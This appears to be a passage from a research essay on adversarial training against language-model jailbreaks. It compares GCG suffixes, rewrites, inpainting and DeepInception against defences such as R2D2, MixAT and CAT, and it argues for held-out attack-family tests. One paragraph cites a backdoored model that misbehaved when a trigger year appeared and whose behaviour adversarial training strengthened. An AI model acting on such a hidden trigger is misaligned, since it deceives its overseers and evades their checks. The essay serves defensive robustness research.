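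However, none of this required an explanation of how a nonsense prompt works. Hu and colleagues chose their best cases by running prompts on the model and scoring the replies. They conclude that training prompts must resemble natural attacks, but both of their prompt sets came from the same diffusion model and differed in how well they worked. To test whether naturalness matters, they would need to compare inpainted prompts with equally effective GCG prompts. A poor explanation could even lead to worse choices, by drawing attention to a superficial property such as the look of an image generator.

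A direct test would give two teams the same model, the same collection of successful attacks and the same training budget. One team would choose training examples by attack success alone, while the other could also use token roles, influence scores and internal measurements, for example to pick prompts that work in different ways. If the second team's model resisted new kinds of attack better, understanding the attacks would have helped in a way that trial and error didn't.

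### Can any sample of attacks cover the space?

No sample of prompts can cover all the possible ones, because there are too many. This is most worrying when working attacks are extremely rare. If only one 20-token prompt in $10^{80}$ made a model misbehave, there would still be about $10^{10}$ such prompts. A single one is enough for an attacker, and a gradient-guided search might find it even though random testing almost certainly never would.

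The experiments fit this argument. R2D2 stopped GCG but not rewrites, and MixAT stopped both but not inpainting. Hubinger and colleagues built a model that misbehaved when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour instead of removing it (cited by Sheshadri and colleagues). Image classifiers have a similar problem, since even the most robust one tested had perceptual manifolds of much higher dimension than natural images.

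A model can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. The best evidence is that CAT, which trains on no suffixes, cut GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 85% to 5%. Training Qwen2.5-7B on suffixes of just five tokens also cut the success rate of DeepInception, a readable attack that uses no suffix, from 89% to zero. These results suggest that the counting argument doesn't prove adversarial training can't work.

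It is hard to know how far the learned rule extends. As with filters and voting, a model that does well against known attacks can fail badly against a new one. A proof could in principle cover untried inputs, but the theorems so far apply to simplified models and give loose bounds.

For now, the most informative test is to hold out whole families of attacks. A developer could train on suffixes and rewrites, choose all the settings using only those, and then test on translations, past-tense requests and inpainted prompts. A good score on the held-out families wouldn't guarantee robustness to attacks not yet invented, but it would be a much better guide to it than a score on familiar attacks.
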